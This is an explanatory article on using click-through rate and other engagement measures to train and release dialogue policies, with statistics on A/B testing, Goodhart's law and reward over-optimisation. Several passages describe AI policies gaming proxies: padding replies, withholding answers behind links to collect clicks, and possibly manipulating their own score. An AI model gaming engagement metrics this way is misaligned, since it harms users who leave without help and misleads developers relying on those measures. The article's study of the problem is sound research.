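# Click-through rate and other engagement measures as the test of when a learned dialogue policy is finished

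## Dialogue policies, clicks and what counts as finished

A dialogue policy is the part of a conversational system that selects what the system says or shows next. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes the traditional design as a chain of four modules. A language-understanding module works out what the user means, a state tracker records the conversation so far, the dialogue policy selects an action based on that record, and a generator turns the action into a sentence. Newer systems often combine all four in a single neural network, but *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (2025) still uses the term "dialogue policy" for the mapping from dialogue state to action. Engineers can write that mapping by hand or train it on data.

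Developers who train a dialogue policy have to decide when to stop training and whether the policy is good enough to release. Many decide by engagement, such as how often users click, how long they keep talking and whether they come back. These measures are proxies, measurable substitutes for what matters, which is whether users got what they came for.

### State, action and reward

*PARADISE*, a 1997 AT&T paper by Walker, Litman and colleagues on how to grade spoken dialogue systems, gives the example of a caller who asks a train enquiry service for a train from Torino to Milano. The speech recogniser mishears the departure city. The state now records that the departure city is doubtful, the arrival city has been heard and the time of day is unknown. The policy can choose among several actions. A cautious policy asks the caller to confirm the two cities, yes or no. A quicker one asks what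 time the caller wants to leave and names the city in the same question, so that the caller can correct it. The caller's answer produces a new state and the policy selects another action, until the system offers a train at 8 p.m. In the paper's two sample dialogues, the cautious policy reaches that offer in 23 utterances and the quicker one in 10.

The reward is the number that training tries to make as large as possible. A designer might award 20 points for the right train and subtract one for every utterance, which gives the cautious dialogue 20 − 23 = −3 and the brisk one 20 − 10 = 10. Reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods, searches for the policy π with the highest expected total:

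$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The learned policy depends heavily on how the designer sets the rewards. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that most work up to then rewarded task completion and penalised length, with weights that researchers had chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. If each utterance earned a point instead of losing one, the same algorithm trained on the same calls would learn to prolong them. Both conventions are in use. In their overview, Gao and colleagues describe turns per session as something to minimise in question answering and booking tasks and to maximise in social chat. Their sample conversation includes all three kinds of dialogue. A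 user admits to a poor weekend, asks where sales are lagging, then has the system set up a meeting, so an extra turn may be welcome at the start but a nuisance by the end.

### Two things called completion

A single conversation can succeed by ending in a booking, a download or a click. In *Towards personalized dialog policies for conversational skill discovery*, Amazon researchers counted a dialogue with a voice assistant as successful if it ended in the launch of a skill, which is roughly an app for the assistant. The policy itself is complete when its developers declare it trained or clear it for release, and the test it has to pass is its completion condition. Developers often judge a policy by the share of its conversations that succeed.

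The rule for stopping training can have little to do with a policy's quality. Walker, Fromer and Narayanan (1998), in *Learning Optimal Dialogue Strategies*, trained ELVIS, a system for hearing email over the telephone, on 232 dialogues with real people. Their algorithm kept re-estimating the value of each strategy and stopped once successive estimates differed by less than 5% of the range of performance scores. Training would stop just as readily under this rule if every available strategy were bad, because the rule tests only whether the estimates have settled. Frampton and Lemon describe an early air-travel policy that converged after exploring 111 states with a simulated traveller, but its developers never tested it with a real one.

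Before release, developers usually run an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to the old or the new version and compares the two. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at ByteDance, from training to deployment, for a policy that suggests opening questions to people who have opened a chatbot but typed nothing. The team trained the policy to raise a predicted-engagement score while keeping its suggestions varied, compared candidate versions offline on the same two qualities, ran A/B tests for more than a month, and deployed the result. They did not use a fixed click-through rate to decide when to stop training, and published reports on such systems seldom give one. Developers mostly use clicks as a reward in training, to choose between versions, and to decide whether to release one.

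### Click-through rate and its relatives

Click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. If an assistant shows four suggested questions to each of 1,000 people, that makes 4,000 showings, and 200 clicks give a CTR of 200 / 4,000 = 5%. Dividing the same 200 clicks by the 1,000 people gives 20%, so it is important to check the denominator.

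Teams tend to report the results of release tests as lift, the percentage change of a measure in the test group relative to the control group. Zheng and colleagues measured a CTR lift of 94.25 per thousand, or about 9.4%. (Their abstract prints the figure with a percent sign, which would mean that clicks had almost doubled.) A lift of 9.4% would raise a CTR of 5% to about 5.5%. Other measures rose far less. The number of days a week on which people used the product rose by 1.84 per thousand, and the share of users who started a conversation rose by 1.27 per thousand, even though clicking a suggestion counts as starting one. Without base rates, we can't tell whether few people use the suggestions or most of the extra clicks came from people who would have typed something anyway.

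CTR also depends on the user, the request and what the system showed. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S.*, reported panel data in which adverts inside ChatGPT had a CTR above 1% in four markets but not in the U.S. A developer who set the threshold at 1% would pass the adverts in one country and fail them in another, even without the random variation in any rate based on few showings.

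When users have nothing to click, developers count other things, such as turns per session (the average number of exchanges in one sitting), reactions (the hearts and thumbs users attach to a reply) and return visits. Return visits need a time window. *Sports Agent* (2026), on a conversational data-analysis system, uses the share of users who come back exactly seven days after their first recorded visit. That share was 2.39 times as high with a new version in October 2026 as with the old one in July, and the share of sessions with three or more questions was 1.5 times as high. Users had different sport to ask about in the two months and were not randomly assigned to a version, so the sporting calendar may explain part of the gain. *SkillChain* (2026), on a shopping assistant that works from images, adds the seconds a user spends on a reply and whether the user scrolls to the end of it.

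### The older standard: task success minus cost

The PARADISE framework of Walker and colleagues scores a dialogue by what it achieved, less what it cost the user:

$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

κ measures task success. Researchers compare the details from the conversation (cities, times) with an answer key and correct for chance: κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of details that match the key and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. Each c_i is a cost, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The function 𝒩 puts κ and the costs on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. To set the weights α and w_i, researchers ask a sample of users how satisfied they were, then use linear regression to find how strongly success and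 each cost predict the answers.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for the two train policies. The cautious one gets 79.5% of details right and the brisk one 59%. With chance agreement at 7.9%, the κ values are 0.777 and 0.555, so the cautious policy wins on task success alone. A regression on 16 invented callers then gives task success a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. With these weights the brisk policy scores higher, 0.44 to −0.44, though with so few callers the difference is only a trend. Its callers needed 10 repair utterances on average, while the cautious policy's callers needed 27. The method is attractive because users' own satisfaction determines how much accuracy counts relative to annoyance. The ELVIS researchers also used the score as a reward.

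The formula's weakness is that it needs an answer key. In the ELVIS experiments the researchers assigned the tasks, such as finding out where and when Kim's meeting was, so they knew the right answer before each call. A live system has no such key. Su points out in a doctoral thesis that often only the user knows the goal of the conversation, that asking whether the system met it can be intrusive, and that users' answers vary a good deal in reliability. Some users have no definite goal. On the ByteDance opening screen the policy has to act before the user has typed anything, and a person chatting for company may never have a goal that anyone could write down as a list of details. Without a key, κ can't be calculated and only the costs remain in the formula, so a policy would score best by ending the conversation at once.

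The weights also transfer poorly, and Walker and colleagues themselves warned against applying them to other tasks. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes PARADISE as mainly a baseline against which researchers compare newer methods.

### The case for counting behaviour

Engagement measures need no answer key, and users produce the data simply by using the product. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that such data require no labelling work, which makes them cheap to collect at almost any scale. The paper also notes, however, that a lack of feedback is ambiguous, since a satisfied reader may still choose not to copy the answer.

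They are also plentiful where deliberate feedback is scarce. *UXBench* (2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with an AI assistant and found 65 presses of the dislike button. In the same sessions it found 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. Anyone who waited for the button would have missed nearly all of it. (The figures cut the other way as well. A repeated request adds a turn to the session, so a developer who counts turns would enter many of these failures as successes.)

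Clicks also come from the people the product is for, in the situations where they use it, whereas a simulated user does what its programmer expected and a paid tester pursues a goal that somebody else wrote. Clicks keep coming as tastes change, and Zheng and colleagues periodically rerun their training to follow those changes. A survey-based formula would need a new survey each time.

Clicks can also bring in revenue. Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don't Know What 'Good' Looks Like*, reported that advertisers in ChatGPT were paying between $3 and $22 per click. At a CTR of 1%, a thousand showings bring ten clicks, worth $30 to $220. A company can care about this revenue without a theory of user satisfaction, and a release test that uses CTR directly helps show whether the company can afford to keep the service running.

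Careful developers are selective about which engagement measure they use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper by Meta researchers, considers thumbs ratings, continued conversation and next-day returns before choosing the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The signal had to be common enough to train on, correlated with long-term satisfaction and hard to misread. These criteria are sensible, but the paper's evidence for the link to long-term satisfaction is user retention, which is itself an engagement measure.

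An earlier experiment at MIT compared rewards based on deliberate feedback with rewards based on observed behaviour. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) argued that asking people to press a button or file a report "does not scale". They collected 14,232 pairs of user message and reply from conversations with more than 40 chatbots, then trained new policies on this stored data, each with a different reward. Paid raters chatted with the policies and scored them on five qualities, including fluency and empathy, using seven-point scales. The scores totalled 13.0 for the policy trained on upvotes and downvotes, 13.6 for the one trained on conversation length, and 15.4 for the one trained on the sentiment in users' replies.

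The margins of error, about a point and a half either way, overlap, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the scarcity of votes behind it. Users were instructed to vote and still voted too rarely to give a good training signal. Sentiment, which measures how people responded, came first, while the count of how long they stayed did little better than the votes. Jaques and colleagues conceded that their behavioural rewards were an imperfect proxy for quality. One policy, with nothing to keep it close to ordinary language, learned to ask a question in every turn and to make every reply as long as the system allowed. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy rises while the real goal stalls or falls.

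### XiaoIce

Microsoft designed XiaoIce, a companion chatbot launched in China in May 2014, for engagement. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) set out to maximise the expected number of conversation turns per session. They averaged this count over millions of users and typically one to six months, because a short-run count is easy to inflate. A reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can prolong a conversation, but few people return to a chatbot that talks like that. A skill that quickly finds a song or a weather forecast shortens the current session but, they argue, gives people a reason to come back.

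The developers A/B tested new components, measuring turns per session and the number of active users. A module for changing the subject when conversation flagged added half a turn per session over a one-month test. A module for reading users' emotions made no significant difference to turns, but active users in its test on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months, and it became the central feature of the 2018 version. Small skills first went through a laboratory trial, which could measure task completion and user ratings. After release, the developers monitored how often people used each skill and retired those that failed. They also used engagement to produce training labels, rating the quality of comments on users' photographs from logs of how often users had followed up on each comment.

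The project succeeded by its own measure, turns per session. The average rose from 5 in 2014 to 23 in 2016 and stayed there through July 2018, by which time XiaoIce had 660 million users. Zhou and colleagues put the figure for conversations between people at 9, so it is hard to treat turns per session as a simple scale of quality. The longest text conversation in their logs ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes. Such a conversation scores extremely well on turns per session, but the developers put a 30-minute timeout on each session to protect users' health by making people in very long conversations take breaks.

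## The mathematics of a click-through threshold

XiaoIce's developers could watch an average over months and millions of users. A team that releases policies by click-through rate usually wants a yes or no within weeks, so it needs a rule that separates a real rise from a chance one. Suppose an A/B test shows items n times under the old policy and n times under the new one, and the two CTRs come out at p₀ and p₁. The lift is L = p₁/p₀ − 1, and the team releases the new policy if

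$$L - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(L) > m, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(L)\approx\frac{p_1}{p_0}\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{n\,p_0}+\frac{1-p_1}{n\,p_1}}$$

SE(L) is the standard error of L, the typical size of its chance error. The left-hand side of the inequality is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the lift, and m is a margin the team sets before the test.

Say the old policy gets 6,080 clicks from 121,600 showings, a CTR of 5%, and the new one gets 6,384 clicks from the same number, a CTR of 5.25%. The relative lift is 5%, with a standard error of 1.8% and a lower limit of 1.4%. The new policy passes if the required margin is zero but fails if it is 2%, even though the estimated lift is 5%.

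The formula treats every showing as an independent trial. Four suggestions on one screen, or thirty screens shown to one person, carry less information than the same number of showings to separate people, so the correct interval is wider than the formula gives. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Power Analysis is Essential* against assigning users at random and then analysing visits as if they were independent. In their own experiments, they assigned users at random and also analysed the results by user.

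### Sample size

A team can work out in advance how many showings it needs. For a baseline rate p and a rise of δ, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

As *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) explains, the 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise of size δ if there is one. From a baseline of 5%, detecting a rise of 0.25 points takes 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0025² = 121,600 showings per group. Because δ is squared, detecting a rise half that size takes four times as many showings, or 486,400 per group.

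Kohavi and Linowski's team regard a rise from 5% to 5.25% as a large win. They cite 250 experiments on Airbnb's search results, in which the average successful change improved conversion by 0.3%. To detect a 0.3% lift in CTR, from 5% to 5.015%, a team would need about 34 million showings in each group, so most products have too few showings to detect changes of ordinary size.

The same arithmetic helps explain why developers like clicks. In terms of the lift L, the formula becomes 16(1 − p)/(pL²), so rare events need large samples. Detecting a 5% lift in purchases that follow 0.5% of showings takes about 1.27 million showings per group, about ten times as many as for clicks at 5%. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) ran eight A/B tests with a median of 2.4 million users each. They still had too few users to study revenue or purchases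 within a practical time, so they used measures such as CTR instead.

### Repeated looks

Few teams wait until the last showing before they look at the results. If a developer checks at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, a version with no effect has five chances to produce one. Five independent checks would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%. These checks overlap, since the first week's data are still in the total at the fifth look, and the actual rate is about 14%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, which draws on calculations by the statistician Pocock, puts it at 8% for two looks, 14% for five and 19% for ten. With unlimited looks a false alarm is certain. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) reached 14.2% for five looks by simulating 200,000 launches of a feature that did nothing.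 (The medical guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives 19% for five looks, which is Pocock's figure for ten.)

Half of these false alarms favour the new version, so with five looks a useless policy passes about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%. If a developer retrains the policy every week and tests each version on fresh users, the tests share no data, so five useless versions have the full 22.6% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

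Statisticians have several ways to correct for repeated looks at the data. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries require very strong evidence at the early looks and close to the usual amount at the last. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that these boundaries kept errors near 5%, while one interim look added between 0.4% and 3.8% to the maximum sample. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) develops p-values that stay correct however often a developer looks and whenever the test stops. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial service at Adobe that uses intervals with the same property.

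Even a well-run test leaves more doubt than its 5% suggests. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use Bayes' rule to find the chance that a significant win is false:

$$P(\text{no effect}\mid\text{win}) = \frac{a\,q}{a\,q + b\,(1-q)}$$

Here q is the share of tested versions that have no real effect, a is the chance that such a version wins anyway, and b is the chance that a version with a real effect wins. If one new policy in ten truly raises CTR (q = 0.9), with a = 0.025 and b = 0.8, then 22% of the winners are false. If experimenters check for a winner five times during each test without correcting for the repeated checks, that share rises above 40%.

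### The best of ten

Picking the version with the highest measured CTR tends to overstate its true CTR, even when nobody checks the results early. Suppose ten versions all have a true CTR of 5% and each gets 10,000 showings. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's measured CTR will average about 5.34%, a 6.7% lift due entirely to chance. With 121,600 showings each, it will still average about 5.10%.

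Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the bias grows with measurement noise and with the threshold a version has to clear, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. The bias is therefore largest in small tests of small changes. One marketing study with 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons and other elements raised CTR by 55%. When Kohavi and Linowski's team repeated the comparison on three sites, with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, they measured lifts of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant.

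If every version gets the same number of showings, the inflation doesn't change which one ranks first, so a team can ignore it when choosing a version but not when comparing the lift with a margin. The simplest correction is to measure the winner again on fresh users. *MUSE* (2025) also reviews shrinkage estimators, which pull extreme results back towards the average.

### Position bias and logged data

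CTR also depends on where an item appears. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) describes a standard model of position bias in which a user looks at the item in position k with probability e_k, called the propensity, and clicks if the item seems relevant. The item's CTR in that position is e_k × r, where r is its CTR among users who look at it.

Suppose 90% of users look at the top suggestion in a list and 30% look at the fourth. Over 1,000 showings, the question at the top gets 90 clicks and the question in fourth place gets 60, so their raw CTRs are 9% and 6%. Inverse propensity weighting divides each question's clicks by e_k, the share of users who look at position k, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 60/0.3 = 200. Users who look at the fourth question are therefore twice as likely to click it as users who look at the top one. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses this weighting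 to train search rankings, and developers who learn from real click logs use similar corrections.

A similar weighting lets a team estimate a new policy's CTR from the old policy's logs, without showing it to anyone. If the old policy μ took action a_i in situation x_i and the result was c_i (1 for a click, 0 for none), the estimate for a new policy π is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}\,c_i$$

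Dividing by μ corrects for how often the old policy showed each suggestion, and multiplying by π accounts for how often the new policy would show it. Suppose the old policy showed suggestion A 900 times, for 36 clicks, and suggestion B 100 times, for 8 clicks. The new policy would show A 20% of the time and B 80%. Each click on A gets a weight of 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22 and each click on B a weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the estimated click-through rate is (8 + 64)/1,000 = 7.2%. This estimate is correct on average but sensitive to small changes in the data, because the eight clicks on B supply 64 of the 72 weighted clicks. Two more or fewer clicks on B would move the estimate by 1.6 percentage points. If the old policy had never shown B, its logs could not be used to estimate the new policy's click-through rate.

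In a conversation, the weights multiply from turn to turn. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to give each of ten replies, that conversation gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and can outweigh the rest of the log. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, add that μ may be unknown, since the logged replies often come from people or complicated systems. They also note that any log covers only a small fraction of the possible replies. Their method, ENIGMA, estimates the ratio directly and uses a pretrained language model to generalize to replies the log doesn't contain. Its estimates tracked human ratings better than earlier automatic measures did.

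These methods correct for what the old system showed and where. They don't measure whether a click helped the user, so they count a click on a misleading label as much as any other.

### The denominator

A dialogue policy chooses when to show a clickable item, so it controls the denominator of its CTR. A policy that shows a link in all of 1,000 conversations and gets 50 clicks has a CTR of 5%. If it learns to show the link only in the 200 conversations where a click is most likely, and gets 30 clicks, its CTR rises to 15% while the number of clicks falls by 40%.

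CTR varies with the setting, so a change in the mix of requests can reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose two policies each show suggestions 10,000 times, as follows.

| Kind of request | Old policy: clicks / showings | Old CTR | New policy: clicks / showings | New CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 200 / 2,000 | 10.0% | 540 / 6,000 | 9.0% |
| Information | 160 / 8,000 | 2.0% | 60 / 4,000 | 1.5% |
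| All | 360 / 10,000 | 3.6% | 600 / 10,000 | 6.0% |

CTR falls for both kinds of request but rises by two thirds overall, because the new policy moved most of its suggestions to shopping requests, where people click more. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Random assignment doesn't prevent it. An A/B test gives both groups the same mix of users and requests, but each policy selects which requests carry a suggestion.

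If the team applies the old mix to the new policy's rates, it gets 0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 3.0%, down from 3.6%. But the new policy produced 240 more clicks, which a company that earns money per click would welcome, and the lower rate on shopping requests may only mean that the suggestions now reach less eager shoppers. Clicks per user are a safer measure for a release test than clicks per showing, because the experiment, not the policy, sets the number of users.

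### Two policies and a 20% threshold

A CTR threshold can select the wrong policy even when CTR is measured perfectly. Suppose a help desk tests two policies, each on 1,000 conversations with one link per conversation. Policy A gives the whole answer in the chat. It resolves 750 conversations and gets 50 clicks, a CTR of 5%. Policy B puts the details behind the link. It resolves 600 conversations and gets 250 clicks, a CTR of 25%. A threshold of 20% rejects A and passes B, although B leaves 150 more conversations unresolved.

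None of the statistical precautions would help, because the CTRs already differ by 20 points with a standard error of about 1.5. A larger test would only make the team more certain of the wrong choice.

The harm depends on how far training raises CTR. Suppose a policy withholds details in a share s of its conversations, and therefore gets 50 + 200s clicks and resolves 750 − 150s conversations. If training stops as soon as CTR reaches 20%, it ends at s = 0.75, with about 638 conversations resolved. If training uses clicks as the reward, it continues to s = 1, with 600 resolved. A click threshold that ends training can therefore do less harm than a click reward with no threshold, though both move the policy away from A.

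Combining the two measures works only if the weights are right. If a developer scores each policy by its clicks plus w points for every resolved conversation, A beats B only when 50 + 750w > 250 + 600w, which means a resolved conversation must be worth more than 1.33 clicks. Measuring resolution directly doesn't have to take a large sample. By the sample-size formula, about 150 graded conversations per policy would be enough to detect the gap between 75% and 60%. A grader would still have to decide whether the user in each of the 300 conversations got what they came for.

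### Goodhart's law

This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about it in 1975 in relation to monetary policy. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018 Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise.

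*Regressional* Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If the measure M equals the goal G plus an independent error ξ with mean zero, and both are normally distributed, then the goal we should expect behind a measured value m is

$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M=m]=\mu+(m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}$$

where μ is the average. If goal and error vary equally, half of any apparent advantage is real. The ten equal versions are the limiting case, in which Var(G) is zero and none of it is. Under these assumptions the goal always rises with the measure, so a developer should discount the winner's score but has no reason to stop optimising.

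*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Users may prefer answers of 200 words to answers of 50, and a policy that learns "longer is better" from such data will write answers of 2,000. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal share a cause but the measure doesn't bring about the goal. Under an old policy, interested users may both click more and get more from the conversation. Policy B forces clicks without creating interest, so it raises the click-through rate without giving users more from the conversation. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone games the measure on purpose, as when a merchant pays people to click on its products. A learned policy could also do this if it were capable enough to manipulate its own score.

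The harm from selecting policies by a measure depends on how often extreme errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) keeps the simple model M = G + ξ and varies the distribution of the error. A normally distributed error produces only a weak effect. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than hugely good policies, the goal falls as the measure rises among the top-scoring policies. Choosing the policy with the highest CTR would then be worse than choosing one whose CTR is merely high. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the requirement that the error be independent of the goal. This matters for CTR because the same act gains policy B clicks and loses it resolved conversations.

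### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on a goal rises and then falls as a language model trains on a proxy for it. (This is Leo Gao of OpenAI, not the Gao of the survey of conversational AI.) Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

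They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved by d = √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the optimised policy's probabilities for its answers differ from the original policy's. The gold score R followed

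$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with separate constants α and β for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so d* = α/2β and the highest score is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1) and the highest score is βd*. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2 with a score of 1, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 3 the score is down to 0.75, and at d = 4 the whole gain has gone.

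The proxy's score keeps climbing roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watches only the proxy can't see the peak. Estimating α and β requires measuring the goal at several distances.

Leo Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using values of n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted scores up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more data made the decline gentler, while a larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. A penalty on KL, which many developers add to keep a policy close to its starting point, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The researchers also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh feedback at k equal stages would raise the final score by βd log k if the constants stayed the same. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment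 Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a policy. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the limit on KL, the best possible gain grows roughly as

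$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The achievable gain grows with the square root of log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it doubles the safe KL and raises the achievable gain by about 41%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. A curve in plain log M fitted nearly as well, so the exact square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The proof assumes that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution and that the comparisons reflect the true goal, apart from random noise.

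That last assumption does not hold for clicks. Leo Gao and colleagues state that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. A reward model that learned from unlimited data to predict clicks without error would still score policy B above policy A. More click data can delay the peak caused by a badly learned proxy, but not the loss caused by choosing clicks as the proxy.

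### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a developer could stop training before the true reward starts to fall, without observing that reward. They first measured how often it falls. In small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, they drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, blended them to vary the distance between them, and trained increasingly hard on the proxy. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on random rewards in toy worlds, so it doesn't estimate how often a chatbot trained on clicks will go wrong.

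They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point, η, whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so every reward corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions shows how far the two rewards disagree.

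Training on a proxy can improve both the proxy and the true goal at first, then keep improving the proxy while making the goal worse once the policy reaches the limits of what is possible. Similarly, a man in a walled field who wants to go north but follows a compass pointing north-east makes progress north until he reaches a wall that runs slightly south of east. Following the wall still takes him partly in the compass's direction, but every step takes him farther south.

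The stopping rule follows from the angles. If the policy moves in a direction at angle φ to the proxy, each unit of movement raises the proxy reward by ‖R₁‖ cos φ, where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector, leaving out any part that no policy can affect. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, the movement could lower it once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. So training should stop at the first policy π_i for which

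$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \lVert R_1\rVert\,\sin\theta$$

where J₁ is the expected proxy reward. In words, the developer stops when the proxy rises too slowly for the amount by which the policy is changing. If the wall runs 22.5° south of east, then φ is 67.5° and cos φ is 0.38. The compass is 45° out, and sin 45° is 0.71, so the man should stop at the wall. If he knew that the error was at most 20°, he could carry on safely, since sin 20° is 0.34.

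The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It guards against the worst possible true reward within the angle θ, so it often stops training while the actual true reward is still rising. The proof that the stopping point is the best available in the worst case assumes that the proxy rises ever more slowly as training proceeds. If that assumption fails, training may stop at a poor point, but the true reward still doesn't fall. If θ is too small, the rule gives no protection, and the policy can end up as bad as one trained without it.

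These conditions are hard to meet for a dialogue policy. Its state is the whole conversation so far, so developers could only approximate η by sampling many conversations, which Karwowski and colleagues warn may take a lot of resources and give noisy estimates. Click data also can't supply θ, the angle between clicks and what users wanted. The researchers suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. For a help desk, people would read a sample of conversations and decide which ones solved the user's problem.

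## Experiments with simulated users

Reading conversations to judge whether each user got what they came for is slow, and developers would have to repeat it every time training changed the policy. Many therefore train and test policies on simulated users, programs that play the user's side of the conversation. *MirrorBench* (2026) notes that this practice has a long history in dialogue research. Early simulators used rules or statistics, but most recent ones are language models given a written description of a person and a task.

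Reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, many of them with a policy that is still bad, and few companies would put customers through that. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) points out that simulated users are also cheap and need little data from real people. In research on engagement, they also let the experimenter write the user's goal and so check whether the user achieved it. If two policies differ only in their reward, the experimenter can attribute any difference in results to the reward. A simulation can therefore show that rewarding engagement causes harm under stated conditions, but it can't show how often real people meet those conditions.

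### How closely simulated users resemble people

Two studies from 2026 put people in place of the simulated customers in τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for AI systems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and retail tasks. (This is Xuhui Zhou of Carnegie Mellon, not the Zhou of the XiaoIce paper.) The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators cooperated too readily, gave all their details at once and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake. They also rated the service too highly, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale.

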